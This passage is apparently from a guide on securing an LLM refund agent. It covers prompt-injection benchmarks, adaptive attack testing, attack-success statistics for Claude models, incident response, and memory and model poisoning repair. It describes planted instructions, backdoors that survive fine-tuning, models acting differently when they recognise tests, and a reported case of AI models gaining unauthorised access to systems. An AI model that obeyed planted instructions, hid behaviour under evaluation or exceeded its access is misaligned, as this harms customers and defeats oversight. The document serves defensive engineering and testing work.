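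A proof can cover every possible input to a program. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented machine-checked proofs that Claude wrote for 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some libraries it had to fix bugs before a proof was possible. This kind of work used to take people years. The best-known example, the small operating system kernel seL4, took 20 person-years.

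Each proof concerns an entry point, a small test program that passes its input to the library. For 239 of these, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the guarantee as roughly

for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program exits normally

with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that the chip carries out, so a mistake by the compiler can't invalidate them. They run to 180 million lines, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports, or about 750,000 for each entry point. Nobody will read those, and nobody needs to. A small checking program verifies every step, so a person has to read only the statement and the description of the machine it refers to.

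The guarantee is limited by that description, which models a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most servers have Intel, AMD or Arm chips, which use different compiled instructions, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them, although the bug fixes do. The proofs also don't cover multithreaded programs, larger inputs or any part of a library that the entry points don't use. Finally, a program can exit normally with a wrong answer, so a picture library that passed could still give the shop's photo check the wrong image.

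None of the proofs covers who is permitted to do what. The forged clicks, the leaked LLaMA weights and the stolen Drift tokens involved no memory error, and proofs like these would not have prevented any of them. The proofs rule out one important class of flaw, but they don't stop an intruder who has a valid credential.

Proofs that take less work to write may be more useful for small programs that make security decisions. The invented shop's monitor is a few hundred lines long, and the shop could ask a model to prove that no sequence of requests can make it approve more than eight refunds in any 60 minutes. The proof would assume that the clock and the record of past refunds are correct. An intruder who can change either could still get a ninth refund approved, so the shop would have to keep both on the monitor's own machine, where the assistant can't write to them.

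## Testing the whole system before release

A proof of the invented shop's monitor would cover a few hundred lines of code, but not the language model, the supplier's agent or a payment system that responds late. Many failures appear only when these run together, so the shop needs a test copy of the complete system. The copy should have the same model, settings and software versions, but made-up customers and a payment system that moves no money. The shop can attack this copy and break parts of it on purpose.

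### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Many developers of defences against prompt injection report results on AgentDojo, which supplies a test copy of this kind for everyday office work. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated four settings: an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. They wrote 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives

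(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases

A later version has more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Each case runs as follows:

1. The test program fills the setting with invented emails, files or web pages. It places the planted instruction where an outsider could plausibly write, in something the agent has to read for its task.
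2. The agent receives the user's request and works on it with its tools.
3. A fixed program compares the setting before and after. One check determines whether the agent completed the user's task, and another whether it met the attacker's goal.

Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because a planted instruction that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three scores:

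- Usefulness without an attack is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
- Attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which it meets the attacker's goal.

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so that score means little without the other two. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites a result from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, in which CaMeL scored zero on all three measures with every model. No attack succeeded, but the agents also completed none of the users' tasks. CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting, so the result may reflect those policies more than CaMeL's design.

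A system can also seem secure because its model is too weak to carry out an attack. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal. Narisetty and colleagues had this problem when they tested the defence Progent with a small model. In the office setting, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so they couldn't use that setting to judge the defence. The model had read the planted instruction but just answered the user's question. When they then gave it the attacker's six goals as direct requests, it could achieve three.

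The invented shop should copy both checks. It should run every attack against a version of the assistant with its defences off, because an attack that fails there can't show whether the defences work. It should also ask that version directly for the harmful action.

Testing should also score each harm separately. One attacker goal in AgentDojo's travel agency is to book the most expensive hotel and email the user's personal data to a stranger. The recorded success rate was zero because the agent never did both, but it often did one of the two.

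### Fixed attacks and predictable tasks

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. In the other 91, a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. Like Wang and colleagues, they object that such benchmarks rarely include helpful outside instructions, such as a checkout page that tells the visitor to log in first, so a defence can ignore all outside instructions without lowering its score.

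All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require a change of plan and include a helpful instruction. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Of ten defences tested, almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. The detectors from ProtectAI and PIGuard cut usefulness to nearly zero because they misclassified helpful instructions as attacks. AgentDyn improves on AgentDojo's tasks, but these tests still relied on fixed attacks taken from AgentDojo's standard text.

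Xiang and colleagues add that the attacker's goals are fixed too, and usually look very different from the user's task. A real attacker might use the same tool call as the user's task and raise a requested payment from 100 dollars to 1,000. The hypothetical shop is vulnerable to this because a false refund and an honest one are the same action. In 17 percent of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. In the shop, this is true of nearly every fraudulent email, so a good average on AgentDojo would be little evidence that the shop's assistant is secure.

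Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add attacks, and warned that it is easy to build a weak defence that stops one particular attack. Most teams have still relied on the standard attacks. Adaptive attackers later broke twelve defences, most of which had near-perfect reported scores on fixed tests.

### The four conditions of an adaptive test

The result of an adaptive test depends so heavily on its conditions that a report has to state them. For the invented refund assistant they could be:

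| Condition | What the shop's testers get |
|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | The model's weights, the standing instructions and the monitor's rules |
| What the attacker may write to | Emails, photos, delivery instructions and the supplier's messages, but no server and no part of the monitor |
| What the attacker may repeat | 500 emails for each goal, seeing only the reply and whether the refund arrives |
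| What counts as success | A payment that the shop's records don't support, or another customer's data in any outgoing message |

An attacker's knowledge of the system can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. In AgentDojo, an attack text that addressed the model by the wrong name succeeded in 23.7 percent of cases, against 45.8 percent for one that used no name. The shop should tell its testers everything about the system, because standing instructions rarely stay secret and testers would otherwise spend paid time guessing.

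Testers should check the test payment system and mail server to determine whether an attack succeeded. A reply that promises a refund doesn't count as a payment, although the shop may want to count false promises as a separate harm. If testers try several attacks on the same case, they should count the case as lost when any of them works, since a real attacker would use the best one.

In Narisetty and colleagues' protocol for testing defences outside the model, the attacker targets each part that could be wrong, including the labels that record where data came from, the person who approves doubtful actions, and side channels. They also propose measuring how often the system asks for approval and how much it slows the agent down. These measurements matter because a monitor that sends every second email to staff may be worthless even if it stops every attack.

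### What no success in 649 trials proves

When no attack succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Cheng and Tsao recorded no successes in 649 attacks on their pair of separated agents, so the true success rate could still be as high as 0.46 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. An attacker can send more than one email, and at that rate a hundred independent attempts would have a 37 percent chance of at least one success.

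The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test, which nobody had adapted to a pair of agents. Some of the 649 texts may also use the same idea. If they were all variations on 50 tricks, and all variations of a trick succeeded or failed together, the test would effectively have 50 trials and the bound would be 5.8 percent.

A success rate can also mislead if its denominator includes attacks that were never run. Cheng and Tsao recorded two successes against a design with separated agents and free-form summaries, which they restate as 0.009 percent of all 22,899 attacks in their original pool. But they ran only 649 of those attacks against that design, and some of the other 22,250 might have worked.

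### Why the curve flattens with repeated attempts

The best-known figures for repeated attempts are those already mentioned for Claude Opus 4.5, whose attack success rate rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues attribute these figures to coding tests, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes them to a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The system card, Anthropic's report on the model, confirms this. It describes the benchmark as a test of tool use and gives much lower figures for coding, between 10.0 and 17.5 percent after 200 attempts.

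If the attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38 percent, and a hundred with probability 99 percent. The measured curve is flatter because some cases are much harder than others. If attempts on case i each succeed with probability pᵢ, the expected result after k attempts is

S(k) = average over all cases of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Attacks on the easy cases succeed early, so later attempts are mostly spent on hard ones. A simple mixture reproduces the figures almost exactly: each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of succeeding in 63 percent of cases and no chance in the other 37 percent. This gives an S(1) of 4.7 percent, an S(10) of 34.1 percent and an S(100) of 63.0 percent. Other mixtures would also fit, so this doesn't establish that 37 percent of the cases are safe.

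The flattening offers the invented shop limited reassurance, because the shop has one assistant doing one job. If that job resembles the vulnerable cases, an attacker who sends a hundred emails is almost certain to succeed. The shop can't tell from an average over many other people's tasks which group its own job belongs to. Gray Swan also drew its attacks from a pool that had worked on several models, and a person who studied one of the hard cases might find an attack that was not in the pool.

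### Figures for newer models

Models released in 2026 resist planted instructions much better. The table adds results reported by VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, by *Section 8*, an online summary of a system card, for Mythos Preview, and by The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* for Opus 5:

| Model | Where the attack took place | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% at 1 attempt, 63.0% at 100 |
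| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% at 1 attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Indirect injection benchmark | About 0.1% at 1 attempt, 4.8 to 6.1% at 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | None in 129 scenarios |

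The rows are not all comparable. For example, Anthropic charted Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 both for planted instructions alone and for planted instructions combined with attacks by the user, while the Mythos Preview row covers only planted instructions. Still, the improvement is too large for such differences to explain.

By the same calculation as before, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3 percent in similar scenarios. In Anthropic's earlier computer-use test, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted all attacks, even after 200 attempts. Every 200-attempt figure in that test is a whole number of fourteenths (85.7 percent is 12 of 14), which suggests that it had only 14 scenarios. If so, the true success rate could have been as high as 19 percent. Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks, and three months later attacks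 succeeded against the next model in 78.6 percent of cases, or 11 of 14. The newer model may have been less resistant, but the attacks had probably improved as well.

Anthropic has since released two upgrades of a larger model, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A buyer should look up the exact version on offer and the row of results closest to the planned use, because attacks on Opus 4.6 all failed in coding tests but succeeded easily in a graphical interface. A system card covers a model without the buyer's tools, data and rules, so it can help the invented shop choose a model but can't replace the shop's own test.

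A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's behaviour audit of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audit was not about prompt injection, but the shop can still take the simple precaution of building its test emails from real ones with the names and order numbers changed.

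### Injecting faults

Accident testing starts from faults that happen without any attacker. Xiang and colleagues point out that benchmarks for agents often leave out ordinary errors, such as a retired interface or a missing software package. Engineers produce such errors on purpose with a fault injector, a program that sits between the system and another service and delays, changes or repeats some of the messages. Each test names one fault and the correct final state:

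| Fault | Correct result in the invented shop |
|---|---|
| The payment goes through, but the confirmation never arrives | One refund, and a status check before any second request |
| The payment system takes 90 seconds to answer | One refund, and other emails keep moving |
| The order database returns a different customer's order | No refund and no details in the reply |
| The tracking service returns an error page in place of a date | The claim goes to staff |
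| The same email arrives twice, or again after a long weekend | One refund |

Wrong replies tend to be more dangerous than missing ones, because a program can detect a missing reply, but a well-formed record for the wrong order can pass through every later step. Tests should also resend the same email at different intervals. A payment system that deletes request numbers after a day will pass an hour-long test, but it may pay twice if the duplicate arrives later.

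Faults can also occur together. The invented assistant depends on four services, for mail, orders, payments and parcel tracking. If each service has five possible faults, there are 20 single faults. The four services form six pairs, so there are also 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 combinations of faults in two different services. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the shop should run each of the 170 situations ten times. If its model costs 20 dollars a day for 2,000 emails, or one cent each, the 1,700 runs cost about 17 dollars. Writing down the correct results takes far longer than running the tests.

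One safeguard can hide a defect in another. If the request numbers are broken but the hourly limit stops the extra refunds, the test passes and the shop wrongly believes that both safeguards work. The shop should therefore repeat the important tests with each safeguard switched off in turn, on the test copy only.

### Rehearsing with several agents

The shop can test its own assistant alone, but testing for loops requires a second agent. Ideally, the supplier connects a test copy of its agent. If the supplier refuses, the shop can write a stand-in that imitates the agent's recorded messages, though this will miss any later changes to the agent.

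Testers start a rehearsal with a known number of messages and count all the messages that follow. If 100 messages lead to 250 in total, including the first 100, then 1 ÷ (1 − r) = 2.5, and each message causes r = 0.6 more on average. The testers then change one thing at a time, for example by adding automatic receipts, slowing one agent down or having both agents report an error at once. A simulated clock lets them run a whole night of activity in minutes.

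At least one rehearsal should force a loop by using a stand-in that answers every message it receives. The breaker's hourly limit has to stop a fast loop, and its daily limit has to stop a slow one. If testers wait for a loop to arise naturally, they may never test the breaker.

The shop should also run several copies of its own assistant, as it would on a busy day. If each of three copies counts only its own refunds, the limit of eight an hour silently becomes 24. Staff should also refund some orders by hand while the assistant is working on them, to test whether the database rejects the assistant's outdated request.

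### Regression tests and outside testers

A regression test recreates the conditions that caused an old failure to check that it hasn't come back. Every successful attack or accident, in rehearsal or in real use, becomes a permanent test. The shop runs all these tests whenever it changes the model, the standing instructions, a tool or a rule, because a new sentence in the instructions can undo an earlier fix.

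Each test needs many runs. If an attack works 5 percent of the time, a single run will miss it 95 percent of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The test collection should also include harmless emails that an overly strict system would refuse, such as one from a customer who writes "ignore my last message, the parcel has arrived".

A system that is repeatedly adjusted to pass the same tests may still fail against other attacks. Outside testers, often called a red team, bring ideas that the builders didn't have. They should attack the servers and staff accounts as well as the model, because an AI model can now take over a hardened test network for 168 dollars. The contract should give them written permission and the four conditions of the adaptive test. It should also require them to report how many attempts they made, because finding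 nothing after 3,000 attempts is stronger evidence of security than finding nothing after 20.

### A release rule for the refund assistant

The owner should write the release rule before seeing any results, when nobody is yet tempted to fit the thresholds to them. A threshold can come from the harm. Suppose the invented shop accepts at most a 10 percent chance that someone who sends 100 crafted emails obtains another customer's data. Treating the attempts as independent, it needs

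1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ ≤ 0.10, so p ≤ 0.105%

Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes 2,844 attempts without a success, which the shop rounds up to 3,000. It uses the same number for refunds, although the hourly limit already caps that loss. The whole rule might read:

| Test | Amount | Release only if |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests sent straight to the monitor | 100,000 | It allows nothing that the policy forbids, and never more than 8 refunds in any 60 minutes |
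| Adaptive attempts to get an undue refund | 3,000, from at least 60 separate ideas | None succeeds |
| Adaptive attempts to get another customer's data | 3,000, from at least 60 separate ideas | None succeeds |
| Ordinary emails | 1,000 | At most 20 go to staff needlessly |
| Injected faults | 1,700 runs | No order is refunded twice |
| Rehearsals with the supplier's agent | 30 simulated nights | r stays below 0.8 and every forced loop stops |
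| Regression tests | 60 runs each | No old failure returns |
| Outside testers | Two weeks | No unrepaired finding moves money or reveals data |

The table limits how many ordinary emails the assistant can pass to staff because an assistant that passed on everything would satisfy most of the other rows. A limit of 20 in 1,000 allows 40 needless cases a day, which would take staff 80 minutes at two minutes each.

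A good system can fail this rule by bad luck. If the true success rate of attacks is 0.01 percent, a tenth of what the shop can accept, at least one of 3,000 attempts will still succeed in about a quarter of tests. The shop should still repair the cause, because the tester now has a working attack that others could find. It should then add the attack to its regression tests and run 3,000 new attempts. Simply rerunning the test until the system passes defeats the purpose, because a system with a true rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test but a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

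The rule should name the person who decides and require written reasons for any exception. It can also allow a limited release. For example, if the assistant fails only the refund test, the shop can release it without access to the payment system and have staff issue refunds until it passes.

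## Detecting trouble in operation, stopping it and recovering

An assistant can pass the invented shop's release rule and still fail against one attack in a thousand, and people will invent new attacks after the release. The shop therefore also has to notice trouble in the running system, stop it and repair the damage. In May, the American cyber security agency CISA (2026) published guidance on agents with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations to plan for agents that behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted on the website TinyFish.

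### What to record

Suppose a customer complains on Friday that Tuesday's reply contained a stranger's address. Staff can't find the cause by sending Tuesday's email through the assistant again, because a model's output varies from run to run and the customer notes may have changed since. For this reason CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written by an industry coalition, advises keeping the raw output as well as the input. For the invented shop, a full record would contain:

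| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Each input, with its source and trust label | What did the model read, and who wrote it? |
| Notes and orders that the software looked up | Did an old note cause the failure? |
| The model's raw output | Did the model go wrong, or a program after it? |
| Each tool call, with its request number and result | What happened outside the system? |
| Each decision by the monitor, including refusals | Did someone try several times before succeeding? |
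| Versions and hashes of the model, standing instructions, tools, rules and training data | What was running at that moment? |

The shorter minimum list from the Cloud Security Alliance, another industry group, includes prompts, outputs, tool calls and searches of stored documents. The shop should add refusals, because a run of refused payments may be the only warning before one gets through. Besides the model's weights, it also needs to hash chat templates, tool descriptions and stored memory, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends, because an attacker may have changed any of these without changing the model.

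The photo check, the language models and the monitor each write their own log. The agencies' guidance suggests combining such logs into one that people can read, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Attaching a case number to every entry about an email makes this easy. At 20 kilobytes per email, the shop would store 40 megabytes a day, or less than 15 gigabytes a year.

### Keeping logs private and tamper-evident

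A complete log is also a second copy of every customer's messages, so a thief may want it as much as the order database. The shop can keep the log on a separate machine, where the assistant's software can add entries but can't read or change them. Before entries are stored, a program should remove passwords and tokens and replace each customer's name with a code. The code has to depend on a secret key, or anyone with a list of customers could hash every name and look for matches.

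Deciding how long to keep the text is harder, because deleting it after 30 days protects customers, but some failures take longer to surface. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that one case went undetected for months. The shop could delete email text when the return period ends and keep records of tool calls, refusals and versions for two years.

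SANS, a security training organisation, suggests asking whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could only report finding no evidence of tampering. A hash chain provides much of that proof for a log. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own content and the previous entry's hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An intruder who controls the log machine could recompute the whole chain or delete the latest entries, so a program should send the newest hash to a separate account every ten minutes. The intruder can then change at most the last ten minutes of entries without leaving a trace.

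Deleting a customer's text to protect privacy would break the chain. The shop can instead encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and hash the encrypted version. Destroying the key then makes the text unreadable and leaves the chain intact. Checking the chain detects changes to existing entries, but not entries that were false when a program wrote them, so an intruder who controls the assistant's server can still log false events from then on.

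### Why most alarms are false

With 2 malicious emails among the invented shop's 2,000 a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate emails raises about 20 false alarms. If it catches 90 percent of the attacks, it also raises 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 real ones, so only about 2 of its 22 daily alarms are real. More generally, the share of alarms that are real is

dπ ÷ (dπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of emails that are malicious, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of legitimate emails it flags. Here the result is 8 percent. A perfect catch rate would raise it only to 9 percent, but cutting false flags from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent. When attacks are rare, the rate of false flags matters far more than the catch rate.

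Checking 22 alarms at two minutes each takes about 44 minutes a day, and staff who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully. The shop can reserve urgent alarms for cases with two separate warning signs. Suppose 70 percent of attacks also lead to a payment that the monitor refuses, compared with 0.75 percent of ordinary emails. If the two signs are independent, requiring both gives about 1.4 urgent alarms a day, and nine in ten are real. The urgent alarms miss more than a third of the attacks, so staff should still read the other flagged emails once a day.

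An alarm can also go off when too many events happen within a set time. The example shop's monitor passes about 15 refund claims a day to staff, or 0.625 an hour. If these arrive at random, an alarm set at four claims an hour would go off by chance about 34 times a year, one set at five about four times, and one set at six less than once every two years. Real claims arrive in clusters, for instance after a damaged delivery, so an alarm set at five would go off falsely more than four times a year. The shop should test the alarm for a month without alerting anyone, then adjust the limit before using it to alert staff at night.

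Investigators increasingly use language models to read logs, but the logs of an attack contain the attacker's text. CoSAI warns that such tools can become targets and recommends isolating them. The shop's log reader should have no credentials and no way to send messages.

### The order of response

When an alarm turns out to be real, the shop should limit the damage before looking for the cause:

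1. **Stop the affected actions.** The monitor sets the refund limit to zero and blocks messages to the supplier's agent.
2. **Withdraw credentials.** Staff cancel the payment token and any other token the assistant could reach, then try each old one to confirm that it fails.
3. **Fall back.** Staff take over refunds, and a simple program sends standard replies to everything else.
4. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the notes, settings, model files and logs before anybody cleans or restarts anything.
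5. **Restore a known good state.** The shop rebuilds the assistant from copies that the intruder could not have changed.

Published advice differs on when to copy evidence. CoSAI recommends taking forensic copies before containment, while *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* puts cancelling credentials and blocking outgoing traffic first. For the invented shop, waiting would cost up to 800 dollars an hour in false refunds. The shop can set a limit to zero first because that destroys no evidence, but it has to take copies before wiping a server or resetting the assistant's memory, which would destroy evidence.

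Somebody must also have permission to act. In December 2026 CISA called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, including authorisation in advance (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*). The shop could let anyone on duty stop refunds but require the owner's approval to restart them. Stopping for an hour by mistake delays about four legitimate refunds, which is much less harmful than losing 800 dollars.

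The fallback must be small enough for the shop's staff to handle. Answering all 2,000 emails by hand at two minutes each would take about 67 hours of work a day, more than eight full-time staff could do. The 100 refunds would take just over three hours. The shop should therefore plan for staff to handle refunds and complaints, and send customers with other questions a link to their order's status.

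*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates part of the response. After each tool call, the agent checks its actions against written rules, such as one against copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has broken that rule, it deletes the copy, ends the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans. In tests on three types of agent, detection succeeded more than 90 percent of the time and repair more than 95 percent. But the agent judges its own actions, so planted text that misleads it about the task may also mislead it about the incident. The method looks better suited to accidents than to attacks, and the shop would still need a way to stop the agent that works without the model.

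### Rolling back an agent and its model

Restoring an earlier copy of an agent doesn't restore the world outside it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Safe to Resume?* how this can go wrong in three widely used agent frameworks. In one attack, a restored agent paid the same bill twice because its saved state dated from before the payment. In another, the rollback brought back infected files but kept the result of a virus scan on the cleaned ones. The files and the scan result were both genuine but had never existed together, so the agent wrongly treated the malware as checked.

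In the invented shop, the most likely problem with a rollback is that a one-time approval gets used twice. If a manager approved a refund at 10:00 and the shop restores the assistant's 9:55 state, the approval may look unused. The payment system should therefore keep its own record of used approvals, which rolling back the assistant can't reset.

The repair for a poisoned model depends on where the poison came from. If somebody altered the file, the shop can reload a copy whose signature and hash are correct. If the poison came from old tickets, the shop can return to a version that predates them, provided it kept a list of the tickets used to train each version. Suppose it fine-tunes a new version on the first of each month and finds that a fraudster's first ticket arrived in mid-March. The March version was trained on none of that person's tickets, and every later version is suspect. But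 the March version may lack resistance to attacks discovered since, so it has to pass the regression tests before the shop uses it again.

For a lasting repair, the shop should remove the bad tickets and fine-tune again from the original downloaded model. Training the poisoned model further on clean tickets takes less work, but backdoors can survive it. If the downloaded model itself contains the backdoor, the shop has to replace that model.

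### Tracing and purging stored memory

Changing the model leaves the customer notes in place, including any that the old model wrote while misled. Planted text can enter the notes through an ordinary email, and later notes may repeat it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) therefore tracks how long the original entry survives after an attack and how far its content spreads into new or rewritten entries.

The shop can use its logs to trace where the false note spread. It starts a list with that note, adds every note written in a conversation that loaded a listed note, and repeats this step until the list stops growing. If three conversations loaded the false note, two more loaded one of the resulting notes, and each of the five produced one new note, the list has 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating such entries and recording their links before deleting any, so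 that the repair doesn't erase the evidence.

Searching by source seems to work much better than searching for suspicious wording. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test that planted 30 false entries in an agent's memory and compared seven clean-up procedures. Each received the score

recovery = (harmonic mean of poison removed and useful memory kept) × resistance to reappearance

Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored 0.64, the best result, while a set of content detectors scored 0.036. The deletion method relied on source labels in *memorywire*'s own format, so its developers have an interest in the result. Even so, the detectors' low score is easy to explain, because they look for planted commands and leaked secrets, while the test used plausible false statements.

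Two other experiments suggest that most of the difficulty of repair lies in finding the poisoned entry and sparing the others. *MemPoison* (2026) deleted an entry already known to be poisoned and found that more than 90 percent of the affected answers became clean. In *MemSecBench*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), the agent had to find the bad entry itself, and a repair failed if it lost even one required good memory. Only 56.1 percent of repairs succeeded across 24 combinations of agent software, memory and model.

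If the shop can't identify the bad note from the logs, it can rerun the failed case on an isolated copy of the system, withholding one note at a time. A note is suspect if the harm disappears without it. *MemAudit* (2026) combines this kind of comparison with a search for entries that fit poorly with the rest. For a customer with 20 notes, ten runs per note at one cent per run would cost about two dollars. Withholding one note at a time can miss a pair of notes that each cause the harm alone, because the other note is still there.

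Marking a note as invalid doesn't reliably stop an assistant from using it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old rule and its replacement, and none reliably kept the old rule out of use. Two systems returned both rules and ranked the old one higher, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The shop should remove bad notes from the store that the assistant searches, keep copies elsewhere as evidence, and repeat the original search to check that the bad notes no longer appear.

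### Correcting messages already sent

The shop can delete its own notes but not the supplier's. If the misled assistant ordered 40 replacement vases, the supplier's agent may have stored the order, reserved stock and written to a courier, so the shop has to ask the supplier for help.

The shop's correction should list the numbers of the false messages, state what each should have said and ask for confirmation from a person. The supplier then has to trace what its own agent did with them. An attacker could forge a correction to cancel genuine orders, so the two companies should agree in advance on a phone number or signing key for corrections. The shop should keep messages between the agents blocked until the supplier confirms. Otherwise, the supplier's agent may repeat the false order to the assistant, which could store it again.

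### Staged release and full release

When the shop releases a repaired or new version, it can switch all customers at once or start with a few. In a staged release, it might give 5 percent of customers the new version for a week, then 25 percent for another week, then everybody. It should assign customers at random and keep each one on the same version, so that the assistant doesn't change partway through a conversation.

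The main benefit of first releasing a new version to a small share of traffic is that it does less harm before staff notice a fault. Suppose the new version mishandles one email in 1,000 and staff notice the first error two days after it happens. With a full release, the new version handles 4,000 more emails in those two days and mishandles about four. At 5 percent of traffic, it handles 200 more and mishandles 0.2 on average. The drawback is that the first error takes ten days to appear on average, instead of half a day.

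A first week without failures is weak evidence that the system is reliable, because it covers only 700 emails and is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.43 percent. If the second week also has no failures, the total reaches 4,200 emails and the bound falls to 0.07 percent. A staged release can also miss message loops that start only at full volume and backdoors whose triggers nobody sends.

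Releasing the new version to all customers at once makes sense when the old version is the bigger danger. If attackers are using a flaw that the new version fixes, keeping 95 percent of customers on the old one for a week prolongs the attack. Whether the release is full or gradual, the shop should keep the last good version ready to load, and label each note with the version that wrote it so that staff can delete a bad version's notes.

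### Cline's response, day by day

Cline's 2026 incident is unusually well documented for a company that builds AI agents. Its own account and the public record give this sequence:

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A researcher reports the weakness in the agent that sorts problem reports | – |
| 9 February | The researcher publishes it; Cline removes the agent within half an hour and starts replacing credentials | 39 days |
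| 17 February | Somebody publishes an unauthorised version with a token that staff meant to delete | 8 days |
| 17 February | The unauthorised version is no longer available | About 8 hours |

Containment was fast once it began, but there were long delays before and after it. Cline had a precise warning for 39 days, and no detector could have given it a better one. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes a channel for incoming reports among its preparations. Such a channel needs a named person to read the reports and a deadline for answering them.

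Trying the old token on 9 February would have shown in seconds that it still worked. A simple alarm that reported any public version missing from the company's own list of releases could also have shortened the last eight hours. The version was downloaded about 4,000 times in those eight hours, an average of 500 an hour, so withdrawing it within 15 minutes would have limited downloads to roughly 125. Withdrawal left the added program on machines that had already installed it, so those users had to remove it themselves.

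### Reporting duties and incident databases

Most legal duties to report an incident depend on the data or the industry, and apply whether or not AI was involved. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives organisations 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. According to CoSAI, the Union also has separate rules for critical infrastructure and finance, and all 50 American states have their own breach notification laws. For critical infrastructure in the United States, CISA has proposed deadlines of 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

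Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The invented refund assistant is not a high-risk system. The shop could still have to report a leaked address under other rules, but probably not a night of runaway refunds. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but they are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

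American guidance on AI incidents is still being developed. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) proposed one line of work on attacks against AI systems and another on harm from the systems' misuse or malfunction. An incident like Cline's counts as an attack and one like PocketOS's as a malfunction, but a team may not know on the first day which kind it is facing.

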